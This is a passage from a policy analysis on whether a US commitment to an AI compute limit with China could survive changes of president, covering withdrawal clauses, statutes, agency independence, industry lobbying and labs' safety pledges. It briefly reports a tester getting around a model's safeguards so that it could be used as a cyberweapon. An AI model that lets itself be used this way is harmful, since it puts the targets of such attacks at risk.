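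Finke proposes that an AI agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. If the parties can't agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. That is relatively short, since roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements studied by Koremenos and a co-author require longer notice (four months is at the 28th percentile).

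The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction to date took about four months, so members need to be free of the agreement by then to stay ahead. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

But a notice period that is long enough when two governments are worried about an outsider may be too short when they are worried about each other. Four months is less than the six that Scher and colleagues guess a Chinese company would need to catch up. Six months' notice under the INF Treaty protected Russia more than it would protect China under an AI limit, because the Pentagon expected to need about 18 months to deploy a new cruise missile after first testing it, and at least five years to deploy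 a ballistic one. An American lab that still had its chips could begin a banned training run on the day the notice expired.

The length of the notice period also affects whether a president can complete a withdrawal before the term ends. With four months' notice, a president could announce a withdrawal as late as 20 September of an election year. With 12 months, as in the 2025 draft, the last date would be 20 January of that year, and any later notice would leave the decision to the winner of the election. A Paris-style rule, which bars notice for three years and then requires one year's notice, would take up an entire term. A president blocked for that long might stop enforcing the limit, as Trump did with the emissions target, and for AI that would be worse than an open exit.

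### Reversals in AI policy

American AI policy has rested on weaker foundations than any of these treaties. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results. It was the nearest thing the federal government had to a compute threshold, although it required only reporting. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

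Chip policy changed more often, and sometimes without an election. Biden's Diffusion Rule, issued in his last week in office, would have capped chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. In April it had effectively stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier American limits. It reversed that decision in July and agreed in August to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%.

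In November 2026, the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, so they did not need to import them. A new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

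Access to chips is one of the main things Washington could offer in return for Chinese restraint, but this record makes the offer less valuable. Beijing would have to consider that the same president might withdraw access within months. Even if Washington released chips in small batches, China would be unwise to plan its data centres around the next delivery.

Trump's statements about AI risk changed just as much that autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By early November he said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in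 *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that there should be "minimum guardrails", though Trump told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also told foreign leaders that day that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The November positions are all compatible if the guardrails are minimal enough, but a Chinese official could find support for almost any view of what limit Trump would enforce.

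### What outlasted a change of party

The chip controls that Biden introduced in October 2022 are the best counterexample. Trump loosened them but never abolished them, and when he approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, he still barred its newer Blackwell chips. A 2018 export law that Trump signed authorizes the controls, so no president has needed a new vote in Congress to keep them. Members of both parties support them, and any president who relaxes them has to explain why China should have better chips.

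Parts of Biden's safety policy also survived. The Trump administration renamed the government's AI safety institute and kept it running. Werbach (2025) observes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the government narrowed this work to cybersecurity and alignment, where officials still saw a risk of catastrophic harm. Werbach thinks the two administrations differ more in style than in substance. By June 2026 Trump had signed his own order asking companies for early access to their models.

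The politics that preserved the chip controls would probably work against an agreement with China. Keeping the controls makes a president look tough on Beijing, and so would leaving an AI treaty. New START is a more encouraging precedent because it restrained the United States as well as its rival. Trump disliked the treaty and declined to extend it during his first term, but he never withdrew, and it was still in force when Biden took office with 16 days left to extend it.

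## Legal analysis: can a statute or an independent agency bind later US governments?

Trump could revoke Biden's AI order in a day because Biden had issued it without Congress. Repealing a statute requires passing another one, which is much harder. But one Congress cannot bind the next. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, note that a legislature may not pass an unrepealable statute or require a supermajority to repeal one.

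Politicians can still use ordinary law to make a policy hard for a later government to reverse. This is statutory lock-in, which Levinson and Sachs call functional entrenchment. Their best-known example is Social Security, the American state pension. Congress could abolish it with an ordinary bill, but Franklin Roosevelt designed the program so that the people it served would defend it. He boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. A compute limit would need similar protection.

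### What makes a law hard to repeal

A statute is protected partly by the number of people who can block its repeal. The House and Senate must both pass the repeal, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto the result. In 2017 Republicans controlled both houses and the White House, and they used a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Their attempt to repeal Barack Obama's health insurance law still failed there, by 51 votes to 49. The same hurdles would protect a compute cap from repeal, though they also make it hard to pass.

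About 20 million people had also gained insurance under the health law, which gave them a reason to defend it. It is harder to say who would defend a compute cap. Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that wants its climate policy to survive the next election. It could create tradeable emission permits, so that businesses holding them would fight to keep the system. Congress could similarly sell a limited number of permits for large training runs, because a lab that had paid for one would lose money if the cap disappeared. But China might reasonably object to a limit that works by selling exceptions. The climate coalition could also drive polluting industries out of the country, which would remove their influence on American politics. Doing the same to AI labs would defeat the purpose of the cap, since they could then train abroad.

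Companies' past spending on complying with a law can also help protect it. In 2018 American electricity companies asked the first Trump administration to keep limits on mercury from power stations because they had already spent more than $18 billion on meeting them. The administration weakened the legal basis for the limits but left them in place. A compute cap would require little spending of this kind, because it would mostly require companies to refrain from doing something, and a lab could still use its chips to serve customers.

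### What Congress can write into the law

The most direct way to make a commitment outlast a president is to put legal duties on companies and individuals. The 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention makes it a crime to produce or possess a chemical weapon in the United States and requires chemical companies to submit reports and admit inspectors. If a president withdrew from the convention, these duties would remain until Congress repealed them.

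A president can decline to enforce a legal duty, though. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He kept extending that instruction for about a year, until a deal went through. Apple and Google had removed TikTok from their app stores when the ban took effect, and they restored it after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be penalised. An AI lab that received a similar letter might well start a banned training run.

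Congress can also forbid the president to leave an agreement. A provision of the 2023 defence bill bars the president from withdrawing from NATO without the support of two-thirds of the senators voting or an act of Congress. It also requires 180 days' notice to Congress and cuts off money for an unauthorised withdrawal. No president has tested it. In the Open Skies case, the Justice Department argued that only the president may carry out a treaty's exit clause. That argument would apply here too, and judges might refuse to settle the dispute. Even a president who obeyed the provision could bring the troops home while staying in NATO. Similarly, a president could remain in an AI agreement but turn inspectors away.

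Reporting requirements are an even weaker constraint. A 2015 law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal and that sanctions relief was a proportionate reward. Trump certified twice. In October 2017 he refused, saying the relief was not proportionate, which gave Congress 60 days to reimpose sanctions through a fast-track procedure. Congress did not act, and he left the deal seven months after his refusal. The reporting requirement gave him a regular occasion to attack the deal and did not make it any harder to leave.

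Funding limits have a better record. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on most direct cooperation with China, and the two countries' space agencies have done very little together. At first the ban also covered the White House science office, which still spent about $3,500 on meeting Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department said Congress could not use its control of money to prevent diplomacy, while Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law. Congress then cut the office's budget by about a third.

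But a ban on spending can only stop a president from doing things that cost the government money, and ignoring a compute cap costs nothing. Congress would need the president to keep paying inspectors, but in 2025 the Trump administration avoided spending about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved. It asked Congress to cancel the money so late in the fiscal year that the funds would expire before Congress had to answer, and the Supreme Court let it withhold them.

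### Regulators the president could not fire

All these devices depend on the president's cooperation at some point. For 90 years, Congress tried to reduce that dependence by creating insulated agencies, whose leaders the president cannot dismiss at will.

In 1926 the Supreme Court seemed to rule out limits on the president's power to fire officials, when it held that Woodrow Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. But in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it ruled against Franklin Roosevelt, who had dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the justices accepted that restriction because they considered the commission's work partly legislative and partly judicial, not executive. Congress went on to give dozens of agencies similar protection. The Court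 began narrowing the precedent in 2010, and in 2020 it ruled that a president could fire the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, six Supreme Court justices sided with Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He found the FTC executive because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court.

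A regulator enforcing a compute cap would need at least some of these powers. It would have to define what counts as a single training run, penalise labs that exceeded the cap, and ask a judge to stop a run in progress. The president would therefore almost certainly be able to remove its leaders at will.

The Federal Reserve is the exception, though only narrowly. On the same day, the Court voted five to four against letting Trump immediately remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor he had accused of mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority saw the Federal Reserve as the descendant of a national bank that the First Congress created, with directors who answered only to private stockholders. Supporters of an independent AI regulator couldn't cite a precedent from the 1790s, though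 they could argue that AI is at least as dangerous to leave to politicians as interest rates.

The ruling also makes it riskier for Congress to give an AI commission broad powers. When the Court has struck down agency leaders' protection from dismissal, it has usually left the agency's powers intact. Legislators who gave a commission sweeping authority because they trusted its independence could therefore end up giving that authority to the president. They could write the law so that the powers lapse if the protection is struck down, but then a successful lawsuit would end the limit on AI.

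Congress still has some ways to limit the president's influence over a regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote, which would require minority support on a commission balanced between the parties. These rules make an agency less likely to act, so their effect depends on what the law allows when the agency does nothing. If the commission has to vote before it can punish a lab, a president can protect the lab by firing enough members. It would be safer to prohibit all training above the cap unless four of five commissioners approved an exception, because an empty commission could not approve any. The president could still refuse to prosecute a lab that exceeded the cap, but the lab would have no permit and would be breaking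 the law.

The Court also left room for bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. An independent office that measured American training runs and published the results could not stop a run, but it could show Beijing that the limit had failed. It is uncertain whether judges would allow such an office to enter private data centres while its leaders were protected from dismissal.

### What Washington could already do in 2026

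By December 2026 Congress had not limited how powerful an AI model a company could train. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar later named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Before January 2029 either ban would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to become law. A later Congress could repeal either one, and the president could dismiss the head of the proposed department at will.

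The executive branch had meanwhile acted without Congress. Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

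Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully. It sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny every foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The administration said a tester had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses exposed were minor and that other companies' public models could find them too.

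Commerce could move this fast because export regulations let it tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. The regulations also cover the "release" of technology, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce could respond that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training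 on its answers. A software company sued on 23 June, but the government dropped the restrictions before any court settled the question.

About two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the controls, Tech Policy Press reported. On 30 June he lifted the controls altogether. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as the latest in a series of reversals. The models had been unavailable to the public for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

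On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the threat of export controls has made the framework "voluntary" in name only. Officials finished the framework but had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

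The US government needed no vote to impose or lift the controls on Anthropic, so Beijing can learn little from them about how long Washington would keep a limit in force. The US government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, so this was more a dispute with one firm than a general rule.

Export law also covered only foreigners' access to the models, so Anthropic could have kept training a more powerful one in an American data centre. Just Security argues that even a licensing system for new models would need a new statute or clear support in an existing one, and a ban on training would surely need at least as much. The Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies find major new powers in old laws, so a president who wanted a compute cap to survive in court would have to go to Congress.

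### A compute cap from 2027 to 2029

Suppose Congress passes a statute limiting AI, and Trump signs it on 1 July 2027 as part of a deal with Xi. It prohibits training runs above a fixed number of FLOP, with prison terms for executives and large fines for companies. Four of five commissioners must approve any exception. The president must certify Chinese compliance every 90 days and may not leave the deal without Congress's approval. Anyone whose business suffers because a competitor exceeds the cap can sue that competitor.

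The law works for the first year and a half. Then a candidate who called the cap a gift to China wins the 2028 election and takes office on 20 January 2029. The new president's party has 53 senators, too few to overcome a filibuster, so repeal fails. The party could cut the commission's funding through the budget procedure, but that procedure is for taxes and spending and probably wouldn't allow it to abolish the cap.

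So the president leaves the law in place and tells the Justice Department not to enforce it. The commissioners object, and the president fires them. In April the president declines to certify that China is complying, and Congress does not respond. The ban on withdrawal never applies, because nobody has announced a withdrawal.

The labs must now decide whether to trust the president's assurances. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so a lab that broke the cap with a training run in March 2029 could face charges until March 2034, more than a year after the next inauguration. The president could pardon the executives before leaving office and settle the government's civil claims for little money. A cautious company might still hold back for a few months, as Apple and Google did for a few weeks in the TikTok case. But a company that thinks it can build superintelligence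 by 2030 might not worry much about fines in 2034.

Private lawsuits would be the hardest part of the law for the president to disable. If one lab starts a banned run, a competitor that has obeyed the cap can ask a judge to stop it. The defendant would probably argue, citing *Slaughter*, that only the executive branch may enforce the law on the public's behalf. The competitor would have a good reply, since it is suing over its own losses, as companies do in antitrust cases. But if every major lab would rather race than have the cap enforced, none of them will sue.

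If the president signed a public order not to enforce the cap, Beijing would learn of it that day. But it might not learn of private assurances like the letters Commerce sends to exporters, and American labs could then be months into larger runs while the law still appeared to be working. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring labs to publicly announce every large run before it begins, and by letting competitors sue labs that fail to announce a run or that exceed the cap.

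Some invented numbers illustrate how much the statute helps. Suppose Beijing sees a 40% chance that the winner of the 2028 election will want to end the limit. Such a president would succeed within a year 95% of the time without a statute, but only 70% of the time with one, because of lawsuits and nervous company lawyers. The statute therefore raises the chance that the limit survives 2029 from 62% to 72%. Both figures lie between the two thresholds in the earlier example, which were one third with early warning and 80% without it. With these numbers, the public announcements could matter more to Beijing than the extra ten points.

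## Lobbying and company conduct: how US industry affects AI limits

If a president refused to enforce a compute cap, the cap would survive only if AI companies obeyed it anyway or sued rivals that didn't. By then, the same companies would have tried to shape the cap and lobbied the senators deciding whether to approve an agreement with China. Beijing can get some idea of what to expect from how the companies have spent their money and how well they have kept earlier promises.

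### Money in Washington and in the midterms

US law requires companies to report quarterly what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, which was 61% more than a year earlier according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

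These reports leave out advertising, campaign donations and a chief executive's own conversations with the president. More lobbying also doesn't always mean more opposition to limits. Anthropic has supported stricter chip controls and a state safety law that other companies resisted.

The companies' executives and investors put much more money into the November 2026 elections. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs, dominated by two networks, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

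| Network | What it wants | Main donors | Spending on races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna ($25 million together) | $37.6 million |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic and some of its staff | About $26 million |

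The first total comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, and the second adds up the Democratic and Republican arms in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Trackers' figures differ for some of this money. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by industry-aligned super PACs at only $27.9 million, against $44.4 million by groups that want more regulation. Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. In April the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), well above what its election filings show.

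It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic's money helped fund election campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to Public First's parent nonprofit on condition that the money not pay for elections. But the nonprofit supplied about $15 million of the $20.7 million that Public First's Democratic arm had raised by the end of September. Even if the nonprofit respected the condition, Anthropic's gift could have freed other donors' money for campaigning.

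The largest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's main AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher told the two companies behind the money, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

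By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. That record is weak evidence of influence, because a super PAC can improve it by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

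Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First also did badly in some close races. In Florida, it spent $857,000 on a Republican who lost to a Democrat backed by a much smaller contribution from Leading the Future.

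Groups that campaigned against the industry did better. Tomorrow Together, which supports regulating AI and data centres, won all six races it entered. But Democrats were winning almost everywhere, and Hiscott and Hendrycks caution in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had pro-AI records. Judging whether those records hurt them would require knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts also had pro-AI records.

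In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending may still have made some legislators more cautious, since those who saw $8 million spent against Bores might avoid the subject. But the elections gave Beijing little reason to think that the industry can decide who sits in the Congress that would vote on an AI agreement.

### What the industry has won and lost

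Votes and laws show the industry's influence better than lobbying spending does. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had lobbied for the moratorium. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed it as too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

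That vote makes the industry look weaker than it was. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians and child safety laws. She withdrew hours before the vote. Knowing he would lose, Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium. Overriding state laws lacked a majority that night, but not all 99 senators who voted for removal opposed the idea.

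Supporters tried again that autumn to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill, but failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Leading the Future was still campaigning for an override in November 2026.

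The industry did better in the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a powerful model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. That law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, or pay up to $1 million per violation.

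New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, the law Bores had co-written, originally prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the law closer to California's.

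The California and New York legislatures both voted to limit deployment, but their governors replaced those limits with safety transparency requirements. Lobbying was one reason, but Newsom also objected that SB 1047 regulated models based on their size rather than their use, and Hochul wanted rules that matched California's. The companies still got much of what they asked for, and neither state limited what a lab may train.

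Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China depended mainly on the president. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology if they could buy it. He met Trump in July 2025, days before the administration reversed its block on the H20 chip. Nvidia also fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling their best chips to China. Microsoft supported the act, and the Senate added it to the defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version in December. Some White House advisers already agreed with Huang, so it's hard to know how much Nvidia's lobbying changed. The lobbying didn't prevent the administration from tightening the rules on rented chips in November 2026.

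This record suggests that AI companies are better at blocking or weakening a law than at getting one passed. An industry opposed to an AI treaty would need only 34 senators to stop it. But once Congress had written a compute cap into law, companies would need both houses to repeal it, and they have repeatedly failed to get Congress even to override state laws. Beijing should therefore expect industry to make a statutory limit hard to obtain, and should worry less that industry will get one repealed. Nvidia's experience suggests that the greater danger is a chief executive persuading a president not to enforce the limit.

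### Voters against data centres

Local elections showed that the industry's money has little influence when people can vote directly. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

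These voters might defend a limit on AI the way pensioners defend Social Security. But most of them were objecting to electricity bills, water use and noise near their homes. A training cap might do nothing about those problems, because companies also need data centres to run the models they already have. A company that can't build in one county can try another, or go abroad, where American regulators would find it harder to inspect its chips.

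Local bans could make an agreement harder to negotiate. They slow American companies without requiring anything of China. If Beijing expects American voters to impose part of a limit anyway, it has less reason to make concessions in exchange for one. American officials who see construction slowing at home may also feel less able to accept a further restriction.

### Growth, share prices and the race with China

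A president who signed an AI limit would restrict one of the main sources of American economic growth. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up 4% of the economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment accounted for about 39% of growth in the first nine months of that year.

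Neither figure shows how much growth a limit would remove. The United States imports many of its servers and chips, and imports don't count towards its output. Furman also pointed out that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries. A cap on training would still let companies build data centres for their customers.

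Share prices could react faster than the economy. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan calculated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would cost American households about $20 trillion.

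Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-related companies make up 40% of the stock market and a compute ceiling cuts their value by a quarter. The whole market would fall by 10%. If investors later learned that the United States was leaving the agreement, and prices returned to their old level, the market would rise by about 11%. That gain would tempt a president worried about an election, as well as shareholders with access to the president.

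The losses would fall unevenly. Nvidia would suffer if labs no longer needed chips for ever larger training runs, but a lab might become more profitable if it could keep selling its existing models without paying to train their successors. Negotiators could offset some of Nvidia's losses by agreeing to relax US chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. Nvidia would then gain customers in China and have a reason to defend the agreement, or at least the part that let it sell chips there.

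The companies usually defend racing by citing competition with China, and rarely by pointing to their share prices. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that wealthy donors to the pro-industry super PACs say they are trying to keep the United States from losing the AI race. OpenAI cited Chinese competition in March 2025 when it asked the White House to override state AI laws. Huang and Amodei both invoke the race when discussing chip sales to China, which Huang supports and Amodei opposes.

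If a company really opposes limits because of the race with China, it should drop its objection once China accepts the same limit and inspectors can check compliance. A company that still objected would presumably have another reason, such as its profits or a belief that inspections won't work. Some companies may sincerely doubt inspections, and better verification would help persuade them.

### Can a company bind itself?

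In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. Nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

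A company that scored zero might still have good security for its models and say nothing about it. But a rival government, like the researchers, can't give a company credit for compliance it can't see.

The pledge that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 comes closer to a restraint commitment. The signatories promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks published by then against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores measure the quality of the written plans, and a company might follow a poor plan faithfully, but thresholds that vague are easy to satisfy.

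Companies have since weakened some of their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors pressed ahead.

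AI companies face the same commitment problem with each other that the two governments do. Their record counts against any agreement that relies on voluntary pledges, but it is weaker evidence against a rule that binds every lab. If Kaplan's explanation is right, Anthropic would find it easier to keep a limit that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek also had to keep. Beijing can't be sure that it is right, because a company under commercial pressure can usually cite a competitor as its reason for dropping a limit.

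California's SB 53 makes developers' commitments a little more credible by letting the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The developer may still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Beijing could at least see the change.

Anthropic has tried another kind of protection by limiting its shareholders' power. Under its October 2026 filing to go public, a Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. The vote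 lapses if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days.

Investors would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to break an AI limit. But the arrangement doesn't stop the founders from choosing to break one themselves, and the company can amend the trust's powers. The structure protects the founders' discretion, which is valuable to Beijing only if it trusts them. Anthropic's strong support for chip controls on China is unlikely to have built that trust.

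### When companies ask for limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

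They suggest basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model an unfamiliar passage and records the probability the model assigned to each word before seeing it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is about 0.35 and the perplexity is about 2.8. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit would forbid scores below some number. Such a limit wouldn't become looser as algorithms improved, as a compute ceiling would.

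Kaplan answered on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without improving its predictions of ordinary text. If Kaplan is right, a lab could stay within the limit and still build the system that the limit was meant to prevent.

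A private pact would also face a problem under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, low bids led to unsafe buildings.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

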